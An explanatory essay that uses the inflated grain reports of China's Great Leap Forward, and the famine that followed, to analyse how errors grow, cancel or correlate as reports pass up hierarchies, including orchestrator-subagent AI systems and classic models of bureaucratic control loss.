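# How errors grow or shrink as reports pass upward: the Great Leap Forward and multi-agent AI systems

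## Reporting chains in governments and in AI agent systems

In a reporting chain, each level receives reports from the level below and passes a summary upward. Governments, armies and large companies depend on these chains because nobody at the top has time to look at every field, platoon or invoice. Many AI systems are now organized the same way. One AI model divides a task among several others, collects what they return and reports to a person. When a report passes through several levels, does its error grow, shrink or stay the same?

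China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign for rapid industrialisation and collective farming that Mao Zedong launched in 1958, is an extreme case. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) reports that the leadership worked with an estimate of 425 million tons of grain for that year, when the actual harvest was about 200 million. A famine followed, and the paper cites estimates of sixteen to thirty million deaths.

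### The Chinese chain in 1958

The lowest level was the people's commune, the new collective unit that ran farming and much of daily life for its members. Taiwan Today gives a count of 26,425 communes at the end of September 1958, an average of about 4,600 households each. Communes reported to counties, counties to prefectures, prefectures to provinces, and provinces to the centre, meaning the party leadership and the national ministries in Beijing. A figure from a commune therefore went through four handoffs before it reached Beijing. A handoff is the passing of a result from one office or agent to the next, usually in shortened form.

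Each office in the chain added up the grain figures it received and sent the total to the office above. If a county's ten communes each reported 1,000 tons, the county would send the prefecture a single figure of 10,000 tons. Even a summary this simple discards a lot of information. If the county's total is 10 per cent too high, all ten communes may have overstated their harvests by a tenth, or nine may have reported honestly while one doubled its figure. The prefecture cannot tell which from the total alone.

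According to the historian Arunabh Ghosh, Chinese statistics in the 1950s relied on complete enumeration. Every unit filed periodic returns, and officials had little capacity to handle the many tables this produced at the grassroots. Reforms to cut the paperwork began in Hebei province and spread across the country in the autumn of 1958. Choh-ming Li, in a history of the statistical system, treats 1958 and 1959 as its period of decentralisation. So the forms were becoming simpler, and Beijing's control over them weaker, in the year the Great Leap Forward began.

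Provincial statistical bureaus and provincial departments of agriculture both prepared reports for the State Statistical Bureau, the national office, and from 1953 the consolidated reports followed a standard national form, according to Chen in *Agriculture*. But both provincial offices worked from the same county returns, so their reports were not independent checks on the fields. The national bureau had no local field offices. Fan and colleagues write that the centre relied exclusively on what provincial officials reported for grain production, yield and distribution.

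Orders went down the same chain. The central government set each province a procurement target, the amount of grain it had to hand over to the state, based partly on projected output. A commune that reported a larger harvest could therefore be told to hand over more grain.

### An orchestrator and its subagents

AI agent systems are built on language models, which are neural networks that have learned from vast quantities of text to predict the next word or word fragment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a language model plus the software that lets it carry out tasks by itself, such as search tools and memory. An orchestrator is a model instance that divides a task among other instances, called subagents, and combines the results or summaries they return.

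Developers split the work among agents mostly because a model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time, has a fixed size. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the model has opened and its own earlier output. In the research system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described in 2025, the limit was 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and anything beyond it was cut off. A big search through company filings can fill that space quickly, mostly with text that won't be needed again.

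Suppose an investor asks such a system whether a pump manufacturer is in good health. The orchestrator writes a plan and splits the question into five parts: finances, products, competitors, lawsuits and management. It starts five subagents and sends each a short brief. The finance subagent searches the web, opens forty documents and fills its own context window with them. It then reports in two sentences that revenue rose 12 per cent last year and that debt is low. The other four work in parallel and return similar summaries. Together the subagents opened a couple of hundred documents, but the orchestrator writes a page for the investor from about ten sentences.

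Suppose that revenue rose 12 per cent, but would have risen only 4 per cent if the company had not bought a rival. This was in one of the forty documents, but the finance subagent left it out. The orchestrator cannot detect the omission, because the sentence about 12 per cent would read the same if there had been nothing to leave out.

The example is invented, but Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes nearly the same procedure. A lead agent plans, creates subagents with specific research tasks, receives their findings, decides whether it needs more, and writes up the result. A separate agent then matches the report's claims to sources. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the documentation for its coding tool Claude Code as it stood in 2026, gives the rules in more detail. Each subagent normally starts with a fresh context window, without the earlier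 conversation or the files that the main model has already read. It works from a message in which the main model summarises the task, and it returns only a summary.

A handoff shortens instructions on the way down as well as reports on the way up. A brief that is too short can send a subagent after the wrong thing. The Chinese grain chain had less room for this kind of error, since everyone knew what a ton of wheat was. In Anthropic's early tests, the lead agent gave instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, treat some loss of this sort as unavoidable, because a single agent keeps everything it has seen in one running record, whereas a group of agents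 has to compress what it knows into messages.

The chain can be longer than two levels. In Claude Code, a subagent can start other subagents, down to a depth of five below the main conversation. Anthropic suggests the feature for cases such as a reviewer that sends out one checker for each problem it finds. The user gets only what the top-level subagent's summary preserves. At full depth, a finding would go through six handoffs to reach the user, two more than a grain figure went through between commune and Beijing. Most chains are probably much shorter. OpenAI's *Subagents*, the equivalent documentation for its coding tool Codex, gives a default depth of one, so the main agent can start subagents but they cannot start more. Codex waits for all the results, then returns one consolidated response. Subagents are now common in coding tools. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026)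 listed seven tools that support them, including ones from Google, Mistral and Cursor.

The subagents in these systems are often copies of a single model, which has no counterpart among the officials of China in 1958. Starting a subagent means running a model again with different text in its context window, and the obvious model to run is the one already in use. In both Claude Code and Codex, a subagent uses the same model as the agent above it when the user leaves the setting blank. Claude Code's built-in search subagent used to run on Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, but by 2026 it too used the main conversation's model, up to a cap. Users can also mix models. Anthropic's 2025 research system put Claude Opus 4 in charge of subagents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a different model from the same company.

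### Four terms for error

*Noise* is error that falls in either direction and tends to cancel when someone combines many independent reports. If a hundred communes each harvest 1,000 tons and each reports 100 tons too much or too little at random, every report is off by 10 per cent. Their total, however, will typically be off by only about 1,000 tons, or 1 per cent of the 100,000 tons harvested.

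AI agents have noise too, since a model picks its words partly at random. An agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next on identical input. *InconLens* (Yan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for diagnosing this problem.

*Bias* is error in one consistent direction, so it does not cancel when reports are added together. If the same hundred communes each report 100 tons too much, the total is 10,000 tons too high. That is a 10 per cent error, the same as in a single report, and adding another thousand communes with the same bias would not reduce it.

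*Compounding* is the growth of total error because each level adds to or multiplies the error it received. If the commune, the county, the prefecture and the province each raise the figure by a tenth before passing it on, a harvest of 1,000 tons is reported to Beijing as 1,464 tons. The total is 46 per cent too high, although each office made only a small change. Errors can also compound without anyone distorting a figure on purpose. If the orchestrator in the pump example accepts a growth rate of 12 per cent when the right rate is 4 per cent, and projects it over five years, its revenue forecast will be about 45 per cent too high even though its own arithmetic is correct.

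*Error correlation* is the degree to which reporters are wrong on the same items. Suppose five subagents answer the same hundred questions and each gets ten wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be wrong on about one question. If they all miss the same ten, the majority will be wrong on those ten, so the five together are no more accurate than one alone.

Errors can be correlated without being biased overall. Copies of a model might all overstate one company's revenue and all understate another's because they misread two tables in the same way. These errors can cancel out over many companies, but asking more copies still doesn't remove the error for any one company.

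Errors cancel only when somebody adds figures up, as the Chinese offices did, or compares several reporters' answers to the same question. Neither happens when five subagents research five different topics. If the subagent that handles lawsuits misses one, the report on competitors will not make up for the omission. Designers have a good reason to keep tasks from overlapping, because overlap costs money, and Anthropic lists duplicated work among the faults that better briefs should prevent. But reducing overlap also leaves the orchestrator with less to compare.

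### Three views and two questions

There are three main views of what a chain does to error, and Reid and colleagues mention a version of each for AI agents.

The first view is that distortion grows with every level, because each handoff loses or slants some information and the next level builds on the result. Reid and colleagues describe cascades in which one AI agent makes a mistake and another reasons from it.

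Other people think higher levels can correct the reports they receive by comparing them, taking a vote, sending work back, or discounting (adjusting downward) reports they believe are inflated. In their view, an extra level may well make the final report more accurate than the ones that went into it.

The third view is that the number of levels matters less than the errors that all the reporters share. Reid and colleagues use the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents that run on similar models fail together on the same inputs. Someone who holds this view would worry more about five copies of a model working side by side than about five levels of reporting.

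These views can all be partly right, since a single chain could lose caveats at every handoff, catch some extreme errors near the top and still pass on a mistake that every reporter made. The disagreement is over which effect is largest, and much of it depends on two questions about the chain.

How errors change as reports pass upward depends partly on whether those who report gain by pleasing their superiors. If they don't, many of their errors may be random, and a long chain that adds up many figures could still produce fairly accurate totals. If they do, the errors lean towards what the superior hopes to hear, and each level with a superior to please has a reason to push the figure further. Copies of one AI model complicate this because they can share a bias from training even when nothing in the task rewards it.

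The other question is whether the top can check what it is told. An independent check gives the top evidence that hasn't passed through the reporters being checked, such as an inspector's own visit to the granary or an orchestrator's own reading of the annual report. A superior who knows that every figure arrives 10 per cent too high can divide by 1.1 to recover the true figure, but without evidence from outside the chain, the superior can only guess the size of the correction. Asking another subagent to look again is a better check when that subagent goes back to the documents than when it only rereads the summary, though it may repeat the mistake if it is a copy of the first subagent.

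## Grain reports in the Great Leap Forward, 1958 to 1961

The inflated grain figures of 1958 began with claims about single fields. On 7 June the state news agency Xinhua reported that a cooperative in Suiping county, Henan, had averaged 2,105 jin of wheat per mu on five mu of land. That is nearly 16 tons per hectare, since a jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare. The national average for wheat that year was about 118 jin per mu, according to tables in Luo's *Several Problems Concerning Grain Production and Sales* (2006), an article in a party-history journal. Fan and colleagues give the first record as 2,015 jin, apparently with two digits swapped.

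By 12 June the same cooperative claimed 3,530 jin per mu from one field, and other places soon claimed more. Fan and colleagues list wheat records of 4,353 jin in Hubei on 18 June, 5,103 in Hebei on 30 June and 8,585 in Qinghai on 22 September. Claimed rice yields rose from 3,275 jin per mu in Fujian on 12 July to 60,437 in Guangdong on 5 September, which would be about 45 kilograms of rice on every square metre. People called these records "sputniks", after the satellite the Soviet Union had launched the year before.

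Inspectors attended many of these harvests, and some tried to check the yields. Li Longhu (2011), in *Food and Entitlement*, studied a prefecture in Guizhou province, given the pseudonym Beijie, and interviewed a former official of its grain bureau. The official had supervised the weighing of a record rice crop so closely that he ate his meals beside the scales. The rice came to more than 1,900 jin per mu. He tested it and found that over 30 per cent of the weight was water, so the local party secretary agreed to count only two-thirds, or about 1,200 jin. The correction for water was sensible, but it missed a much larger exaggeration, because the villagers had piled the rice from several mu onto one.

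### What the provinces reported

The errors extended well beyond a few absurd fields, which alone would hardly have affected the national total. Fan and colleagues compare the 1958 output that 22 provinces reported to the centre with figures corrected later. All 22 had reported too much. Jilin had the smallest excess, at 13.4 per cent. Shandong reported 50 million tons against a corrected 12.3 million, an excess of 307.8 per cent. Henan's excess was 177 per cent, and Sichuan, the most populous province, reported double its harvest.

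Together, the 22 provinces reported 417 million tons of grain, 125 per cent more than the corrected total of 186 million. If each province had been as likely to report too little as too much, the chance of all 22 reporting too much would have been about one in four million, so the errors were biased upwards. The size of the bias varied widely. Beijing would have had to divide Shandong's figure by four and Jilin's by 1.13, but it could not have told from the reports which province needed which correction.

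Some of the figures look as though somebody chose them. Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu each reported exactly 22.5 million tons (45 billion jin), and Sichuan and Hunan each reported twice that. Unless later compilers rounded the numbers, it is unlikely that county returns in four provinces added up to the same total.

### How Beijing discounted the reports

The leaders in Beijing knew that some reports were inflated, and they allowed for it. On 16 November 1958 Tan Zhenlin, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture, and his colleague Liao Luyan sent the party leadership the estimate of 425 million tons. In their reasoning, which Luo quotes, some units had exaggerated and others had hidden grain, but the provinces had already cut the figures they received from prefectures and counties, generally by 10 to 30 per cent. Tan and Liao therefore thought 425 million tons fairly reliable. They were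 sure the harvest was at least 375 million tons and recommended publishing that figure.

The later official figure was 200 million tons. If the provinces really had cut the lower figures by 10 to 30 per cent, those figures must have added up to between 470 and 610 million tons. The provinces would have had to cut them by 58 to 67 per cent to reach 200 million. Beijing then took off another 12 per cent as a safety margin, lowering the total from 425 to 375 million tons. Both cuts were in the right direction, but the final figure was still nearly twice the harvest.

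The inflated numbers caused part of the trouble by changing what counted as cautious. According to *Hyping The Numbers*, a blog's translation of a Chinese article on the episode, Tan had told a conference in October that 400 million tons was guaranteed and 500 million possible. Next to that, 375 million looked modest. Tan and Liao themselves pointed out that it was double the 185 million that officials then gave for 1957, and added that a minority of false reports should not shake the overall estimate.

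| Date | Figure for the 1958 harvest (million tons) | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 1958 | 300 to 350 | Xinhua, after a leadership meeting |
| 30 September 1958 | More than 350 | Xinhua |
| October 1958 | 400 "guaranteed", 500 possible | Tan Zhenlin |
| 16 November 1958 | 425, and at least 375 | Tan Zhenlin and Liao Luyan |
| December 1958 | 375 | The party's Central Committee |
| 26 August 1959 | 250 | State Statistical Bureau |
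| 1961 | 200 | State Statistical Bureau |

Grain purchases already provided evidence against these totals. At the start of October 1958 the Ministry of Grain told the leadership, in a report Luo also quotes, that the state had bought 13.4 million tons since July, about 2.5 million less than in the same months of 1957. State stocks were 3.4 million tons lower than a year earlier, and stocks had fallen in 17 provinces and cities. These figures fit badly with a harvest twice the size of the last one, although late collection could have explained some of the shortfall in purchases, since the authorities had sent many farm workers to make steel. City people noticed the discrepancy too. The American magazine Time reported that they heard of a cut in their grain rations after all the talk of a record crop.

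The first correction, in August 1959, still left the 1958 figure 25 per cent too high. Officials then overstated the next two harvests as well. *Hyping The Numbers* gives original figures of 255 million tons for 1959 and 205 million for 1960, which the statisticians cut in 1961 to 170 million and 143.5 million.

### Procurement, exports and sown area

False figures emptied granaries most directly through procurement. Fan and colleagues explain that until 1957, the state based each area's quota on a normal yield that it fixed for three years. From 1958, it based the quota on estimated output for the coming year.

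Guizhou's plan of August 1958 shows how the new system worked. The province had procured 1.1 million tons of grain in 1957. It now planned to grow 2.4 million tons more than before, and the state would take 40 per cent of any increase. Li Longhu gives the resulting procurement target as 2.05 million tons, almost twice the 1957 amount. Every ton of growth that existed only on paper therefore added 400 kilograms to the quota.

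Nationally, the Ministry of Grain expected a harvest of 300 million tons and raised its procurement plan for the year from 44 to 62.5 million tons. The new plan looked modest because, by Luo's calculation, it was less than 17 per cent of the published harvest of 375 million tons, a lower share than in any year since 1954. But it was 31 per cent of the actual harvest. The ministry later trimmed the plan, and collectors still fell about 14 per cent short of it.

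The effect was worse in 1959. At a meeting at Lushan that July and August, the leadership expected a harvest of 250 million tons. Grain officials had calculated that the country needed about 216 million for rations, seed, fodder, exports and additions to stocks, so they expected a surplus of about 34 million. The harvest was 170 million tons, but the state took 67.4 million, up from 58.8 million the year before, and its share of the crop rose from 29 to 40 per cent. It later sold about 20 million tons of it back to the villages.

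China also exported more grain. Net exports rose from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 2.7 million in 1958 and almost 4.2 million in 1959, according to Fan and colleagues. They were still about 2.7 million in 1960, the worst year of the famine. *Agency and Famine in China's Sichuan Province, 1958–1962* (Bramall 2011) puts subsistence at about 200 kilograms of processed grain per person per year. At that rate, the 1959 exports would have fed about 20 million people for a year. In 1961, China imported about 4.5 million tons more than it exported.

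The false harvest reports also led officials to plant less grain, which helped cause the shortage that followed. At the leadership meeting of August 1958, the Ministry of Chemical Industry circulated a paper on what to do with too much grain, and Mao suggested that a third of the land could eventually go to trees. That December the Central Committee resolved to cut cropland to about a third of its area over several years. The area sown with grain fell from 128 million hectares in 1958 to 116 million in 1959. Luo estimates that this reduced the 1959 harvest by about 17 million tons, more than half of that year's drop of 30 million. The estimate assumes that the abandoned land would have given average yields, so it may be somewhat high. Luo also blames bad weather, the loss of farm labour to industry and weak incentives in the communes.

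### Where the inflation entered

The provincial table covers only the last step, from province to centre. A full answer would need the commune, county, prefecture and province figures for the same harvest in the same place, which nobody seems to have published. The most detailed partial figures come from Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where at least a million people starved.

*The Epicenter of the Disaster*, a chapter of Yang Jisheng's book *Tombstone* (2012), describes how Xinyang prefecture estimated its 1959 grain harvest. After the Lushan meeting, the prefecture's party committee asked its counties to project their harvests. Each county tried not to be the lowest, and the projections added up to 15 million tons. Zhang Shufan, the official responsible for agriculture, thought this was far too high and asked for new numbers. The counties gave 7.5 million, then 3.6 million. Eight of the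 nine members of the prefecture's standing committee found 3.6 million reasonable. Zhang expected between 1.5 and 2 million, and the harvest was just under 1.63 million.

The prefecture cut the counties' first figure by three-quarters, but the result was still more than double the harvest. Zhang then gave the province both the committee's estimate and his own. The provincial leaders were dissatisfied, and the prefecture's party secretary called the county secretaries together to ask for projections again. The prefecture's final estimate was 3.21 million tons. Zhang, in the middle of the chain, had passed an accurate figure upward, but the level above would not accept it.

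In the same autumn, Huaidian, a commune in Guangshan county in the same prefecture, harvested 5,955 tons of grain and reported 23,050. The county set the commune's procurement quota at 6,000 tons, more than the entire crop, and collected 5,185. By the following June, a third of the commune's 36,691 members had died.

In Li Longhu's prefecture in Guizhou, the county returns for 1958 added up to 2.4 times the figure in the later official grain history, and those for 1959 to 2.8 times. The counties filed their 1960 returns around January 1961, when Beijing was starting famine relief, and these were only 13 per cent too high.

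| Place and harvest | Reported or estimated (tons) | Later figure (tons) | Multiple | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huaidian commune, 1959 | 23,050 | 5,955 | 3.9 | Yang |
| Xinyang counties, first projections, 1959 | 15 million | 1.63 million | 9.2 | Yang |
| Xinyang prefecture, 1959 | 3.21 million | 1.63 million | 2.0 | Yang |
| Beijie, sum of county returns, 1958 | 1.88 million | 0.78 million | 2.4 | Li Longhu |
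| Beijie, sum of county returns, 1959 | 1.60 million | 0.58 million | 2.8 | Li Longhu |
| Guizhou province, 1958 | 9.0 million | 5.25 million | 1.7 | Fan and colleagues |
| Centre's estimate, 1958 | 425 million | 200 million | 2.1 | Fan and colleagues |

In these fragments, the multiples are largest for the commune and the counties, and around two for the prefecture, the province and Beijing. If every level had added its own exaggeration, they should have grown on the way up. But the comparison is loose. Huaidian's figures come from an investigation into a calamity, so it was probably worse than the average commune. Beijie may likewise have been worse than the rest of Guizhou. The Xinyang projections also came before the harvest ended, while the county returns in Beijing came after it.

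*Hyping The Numbers* says, without citing a source, that each level added about 10 per cent. Over four handoffs that compounds to only 46 per cent, well short of the real excess. Going from 200 to 425 million tons in four steps would have required each office to add about 21 per cent. Tan and Liao described the opposite process, in which counties, prefectures and provinces all lowered the figures. They had an interest in making their estimate look careful, but the Xinyang resubmissions fit their description.

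Higher offices could still have caused the exaggeration that they later trimmed. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister whom Mao purged after Lushan, recorded a conversation there with Zhou Xiaozhou, the party secretary of Hunan. Zhou told him that superiors kept rejecting lower officials' figures as untrue until, after several rounds, the officials realised that their superiors wanted a false number. By this account, a commune or county wrote down the number, but its superiors had in effect chosen it. Most likely, officials at county level or below added most of the excess under pressure from above, and higher offices then removed too little of it.

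Increases did compound in the orders sent down the chain. For 1959 the province gave Xinyang prefecture a procurement quota of 480,000 tons, and the prefecture added 5 per cent when it divided this among the counties. The provincial committee later found that additions by the prefecture, the counties and the communes had raised the quota by more than 20 per cent. Each office presumably wanted a margin in case some of those below it fell short.

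Local officials exaggerated far less about grain they had to deliver. In October 1959 Beijie reported collecting 280,000 tons, about 6 per cent more than the 263,000 given in the later grain history. The gap was similar in 1958, while reported output was more than double the harvest in both years. Still, some of the grain reported as delivered did not exist. The grain official whom Li Longhu interviewed asked a commune head to show him the procured grain the commune was supposed to be storing. The brigade's warehouse was empty. The commune head said the production teams had the grain, but the one they visited had none.

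When deliveries fell short of quotas based on false harvest figures, many officials concluded that peasants were hiding grain, not that the figures were wrong. Wang Lijian (2019) describes this misjudgement in *廣西反瞞產運動的成因和影響*, a study of the campaign against concealment in Guangxi. The suspicion had some basis. One production team in Guizhou kept four sets of accounts, with the lowest figures for its superiors and the true ones for a few local cadres. But once officials believed in large hidden stores, every shortfall seemed to confirm that belief. Yang tells of a brigade in Xinyang that held four meetings to uncover concealed grain. Under pressure it reported 120 tons, but nobody found any.

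The corrected figures are also uncertain. Officials in Beijie revised the 1958 output several times between 1961 and 1990, and the versions differ by about a fifth, partly because some include processed grain. Provincial officials wanted the 1958 total to exceed the 1957 total, to show that the Great Leap had achieved something. In 1965 they assigned the prefecture a higher figure. Prefectural officials printed it with a note that they disagreed and that the province would be responsible for any problems. Li Longhu concludes that nobody will ever know the true output, and suspects that the 1958 harvest there was smaller than the 1957 harvest. An uncertainty of a fifth is serious for a historian of agriculture, but it is much smaller than the error in reports of more than double the actual harvest.

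### A test of who knew

Officials who received inflated harvest figures may also not have known that people were starving. Fan and colleagues tried to find out which levels of government did know. They couldn't directly observe what officials knew in 1959, so they looked at what officials did with grain.

Their test compares two flows of grain. The central government decided how much grain each province had to send to other provinces or abroad. According to Fan and colleagues, provincial officials decided from 1958 how much procured grain to sell back to hungry villages. If provincial officials knew about the famine, provinces with worse famine should have sold more grain back, and if the central government knew, it should have taken less grain from those provinces.

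The data cover the years 1954 to 1966. For each flow, Fan and colleagues estimate an equation of roughly this form:

grain flow = province effect + year effect + b × famine severity + other factors

The coefficient b, which can differ from year to year, measures how strongly the flow followed famine severity across provinces in a given year. The other factors include population, urbanisation, procurement and rainfall. Severity has four alternative measures: the fall in grain output from its 1955–57 average, the excess death rate, the size of each year's birth cohort in the 1990 census, and deaths of young children in a 1988 survey of about 460,000 women.

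For every 100 tons of lost harvest, provinces sold back about 15 extra tons of grain in 1959 and 11 in 1960. Beijing's transfers did not respond to the losses in either year. In 1961 Beijing took about 12 tons less for every 100 tons lost. It had taken 28 or 29 tons less during the floods of 1954 and 1956, so the system was capable of adjusting. In 1959 Beijing took more grain from provinces with higher death rates, though removing the grain may itself have raised those rates.

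Fan and colleagues conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine in 1959 and that Beijing largely did not until the end of 1960. If they are right, the news reached the provinces but was mostly not passed on to Beijing during that time. That failure would differ from the inflation of output figures, most of which seems to have occurred at lower levels.

The result is suggestive, but it is stronger in some tests than in others. The paper is a preliminary draft from May 2016 and has some slips. For example, it dates the Lushan meeting to November 1959 and gives the rise in procurement that year as both 10 and 14.5 per cent. When the famine is measured by official death rates, the response of sold-back grain to the famine in 1959 is only weakly significant, and it disappears once the equation controls for party membership, a proxy for local radicalism. The response of transfers in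 1961 is similarly fragile when the famine is measured by child deaths.

The evidence on who controlled the sold-back grain is mixed. Li Longhu found that Beijing kept ultimate control of each province's sales quota despite the talk of decentralisation, and his interviewee said that officials from the prefecture down followed the rules. If Beijing approved the extra sales, they would also be evidence of what it knew. But Fan and colleagues cite a later statement by Li Xiannian, the vice-premier in charge of economic planning, that local officials commonly used stored grain without notifying the centre. Central approval and unreported local use could both have occurred, in different places or at different times.

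The biggest assumption is that the government would have acted if it had known about the famine. Fan and colleagues defend this by saying that peasants were Mao's political base and that he reversed his policies in 1961. But a leader can know about a famine and still put exports or steel first for a time, and grain flows alone can't rule that out.

### Other explanations of the famine

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, offer an account of the famine that does not depend on anyone lying. They calculate that after procurement the countryside as a whole kept almost three times the food needed to prevent high mortality. The famine must therefore have depended on how unequally that food was distributed. They also found that provinces that grew more grain per person had higher death rates, but only in the famine years.

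Meng and colleagues' explanation is that the state set quotas in advance, based on past production, and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose two regions have equal populations and each needs 50 units of grain to survive. The state expects harvests of 120 and 80 and wants to leave 70 in each region, so it sets quotas of 50 and 10. Then both harvests fall by a fifth, to 96 and 64. If the quotas stay fixed, the more productive region keeps 46 units and people starve, while the other keeps 54, which is enough. Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the famine's deaths.

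Fan and colleagues reply that quotas were not normally so rigid. In each year from 1954 to 1958, provinces whose harvests fell by 100 tons tended to hand over 24 to 31 tons less. This link disappeared in 1959 and 1960 and then came back. They think the system stopped adjusting because Beijing had the wrong harvest figures. This is a good argument that false reports made the rigidity worse, but it doesn't show that accurate reports would have prevented the deaths. The two accounts overlap more than the dispute suggests, since Meng and colleagues themselves say weak communications and political tension made it hard for the government to respond.

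Other historians hold Mao and the leadership responsible. Bramall includes Thomas Bernstein, Frank Dikötter and Ralph Thaxton among them, and summarises their claim that the party imposed its will on villages and local cadres, and that the famine was not a tragedy of good intentions. Li Ruojian, in *大饑荒形成過程中的體制失敗*, also disputes that the centre did not know. He quotes a Xinhua report of January 1959 to middle and senior officials, which listed 45,000 deaths among people with famine oedema in Yunnan alone. He thinks these officials had the information but did not take it seriously. Such reports understated the famine, and they show that some officials had warnings, but not that Mao grasped its scale. They do make it hard to treat Beijing's failure to act in 1959 as proof that nobody there knew.

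Bramall thinks this literature goes too far. He compared death rates across Sichuan's counties and reasoned that if the centre's demands had decided who died, death rates should have been higher in fertile counties on good transport routes. He found that the variation was essentially random, and infers that local cadres' responses to orders mattered a great deal. He also calculates that even with procurement at its 1957 rate, rural Sichuan would have had only 155 kilograms of grain per person in 1959, well below subsistence. So the food that Meng and colleagues find in the countryside on average was of little help in Sichuan.

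Wuwei county in Anhui lost about a quarter of its people, some 245,000. In *知情、回避与服从*, Cao Shuji used the minutes of the county's party committee to find out what the county's leaders had known. They knew the output, how the grain was distributed, and that people were dying, so false figures can't explain why they acted as they did. The committee avoided the subject of the deaths, as the provincial leaders did, and kept carrying out instructions from the prefecture and the province.

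## The view that distortion grows with every level

Most of the exaggeration in China's grain figures seems to have entered near the bottom of the chain. By contrast, writers on bureaucracy in the 1960s thought that every level adds some distortion, so the leaders of a tall hierarchy can end up badly misinformed even if no single office distorts very much.

### Tullock, Downs and Williamson

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), as quoted by the economics website Econlib, that error grows exponentially with the number of people in a chain. Under exponential growth, each extra person multiplies the error, so a chain of ten people produces far more than twice the error of a chain of five. Government offices also lack the profits and losses that a firm can use to judge its employees. According to Econlib, their supervisors promote people for flattery, seniority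 and popularity instead.

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, made a similar claim as part of a wider theory about officials who act at least partly in their own interest. Some, whom he calls climbers, want power, income and prestige, while others, the conservers, want security and a quiet life. Downs held that officials inevitably distort what they pass upward, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate as the number of levels rises. Leaders may then receive reports that are too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. Distortions accumulate in the same way in orders passed down, so the work at the bottom may have little to do with what the leaders wanted. The paper lists these claims as hypotheses and gives no evidence for them, because the American Economic Association had allowed him only 3,300 words.

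Downs (1967) published the full theory three years later in the book *Inside Bureaucracy*. Part of it concerns screening, in which each official selects what to pass on. Even honest officials screen, because nobody has time to read everything. Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*, a set of notes that cites Downs, gives his rule that the longer the average message, the fewer people an official can take in messages from. An official who can read 40 pages a day can take four pages each from ten subordinates, or two pages each from twenty.

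If each office passes on half of what it receives, a sixteenth of the original material is left after four handoffs, and less than 2 per cent after six. Much of that loss is harmless, since leaders don't want to read every commune's returns. The danger comes from what the offices choose to leave out. If the lowest level has 50 pieces of good news and 50 of bad, and each office passes on 60 per cent of the good news and 40 per cent of the bad, an average of about 6.5 pieces of good news and 1.3 of bad remain after four handoffs. The leaders then see about five times as much good news as bad, although every item they read is true.

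Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, applied similar reasoning to companies. He wanted to know why firms don't grow forever, and his answer was control loss, the part of a superior's intentions that subordinates fail to carry out. In his model, each manager supervises s people, and a fraction a of each subordinate's work serves the superior's aims. A firm with n levels then has s^(n−1) workers at the bottom, but its useful output is proportional to

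(a × s)^(n−1)

With five people under each manager, five levels and a = 0.9, the firm has 625 workers at the bottom but gets the useful work of about 410. A sixth level would multiply the workers by 5 but the useful output by only 4.5. The firm must pay all the added workers, so at some point another level costs more than it brings in.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, extended this model by letting the quality of communication between levels change over time. Their simulations support the pessimistic conjecture in the title, that every hierarchy eventually loses control and cannot regain it. But a simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, and one of Williamson's assumptions is open to doubt. The economist Calvo and a colleague found that control loss need not limit a firm's size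 at all if employees cannot tell when their supervisors are watching. Presumably such employees have to work properly all the time. If employees do know when someone is watching, the limit can return. So the loss at each level depends on how superiors supervise, and may be close to zero in some organisations.

Evidence from real organisations is limited. *The Hierarchical Erosion Effect*, by Gibson, Birkinshaw and colleagues, used data from 4,243 employees at four levels of 38 business units. People's opinions of the same practices became less favourable at each step down the hierarchy. This could be because bad news faded on its way up, but managers may also have liked the practices because they had introduced them, or because their own working lives were better.

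### Three calculations

The simplest model of compounding concerns a number that every office inflates. If each of n offices raises the figure by a share d, the top receives

true figure × (1 + d)^n

With d at 20 per cent and four offices, the multiple is 2.07, very close to the ratio between Beijing's estimate for 1958 and the actual harvest. The match illustrates how quickly modest additions multiply, but it is not evidence of what happened in 1958, when provinces and prefectures seem to have cut some of the figures they received.

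The formula also holds only if every office errs in the same direction. If one office adds 20 per cent and the next takes off 20 per cent, the result is 4 per cent too low. Random errors grow more slowly than biased ones, roughly with the square root of the number of levels. If four offices each make a random error of about 10 per cent, the final figure will typically be off by about 20 per cent, but if each adds 10 per cent, it will be 46 per cent too high.

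The second calculation is for a message that is either true or false, such as "the county has enough grain". Suppose that each office reverses the message by mistake with probability p. The message is correct after the next handoff if it was correct before and the office copied it properly, or if it was wrong before and the office reversed it again. Writing c for the chance that it is correct,

next c = (1 − p) × c + p × (1 − c)

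The distance between c and one half therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2p at each handoff. Since the message starts out correct, the chance that it is still correct after n handoffs is

(1 + (1 − 2p)^n) / 2

If each handoff has a one in twenty chance of a mistake, the message is right 83 per cent of the time after four handoffs and 67 per cent after ten. As the chain gets very long, the message's accuracy approaches that of a coin toss.

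Officials who want to please their superiors will distort bad news more often than good news. Suppose instead that each office has a 20 per cent chance of turning bad news into good and never turns good news into bad. After four handoffs, a report of hunger survives 41 per cent of the time. A leader who hears of hunger can be sure it is true. But a leader who initially thought hunger and plenty equally likely should raise the estimated chance of plenty only from 50 to 63 per cent after a good report. Good news from such a chain is weak evidence, though the leader would probably think it stronger than it is.

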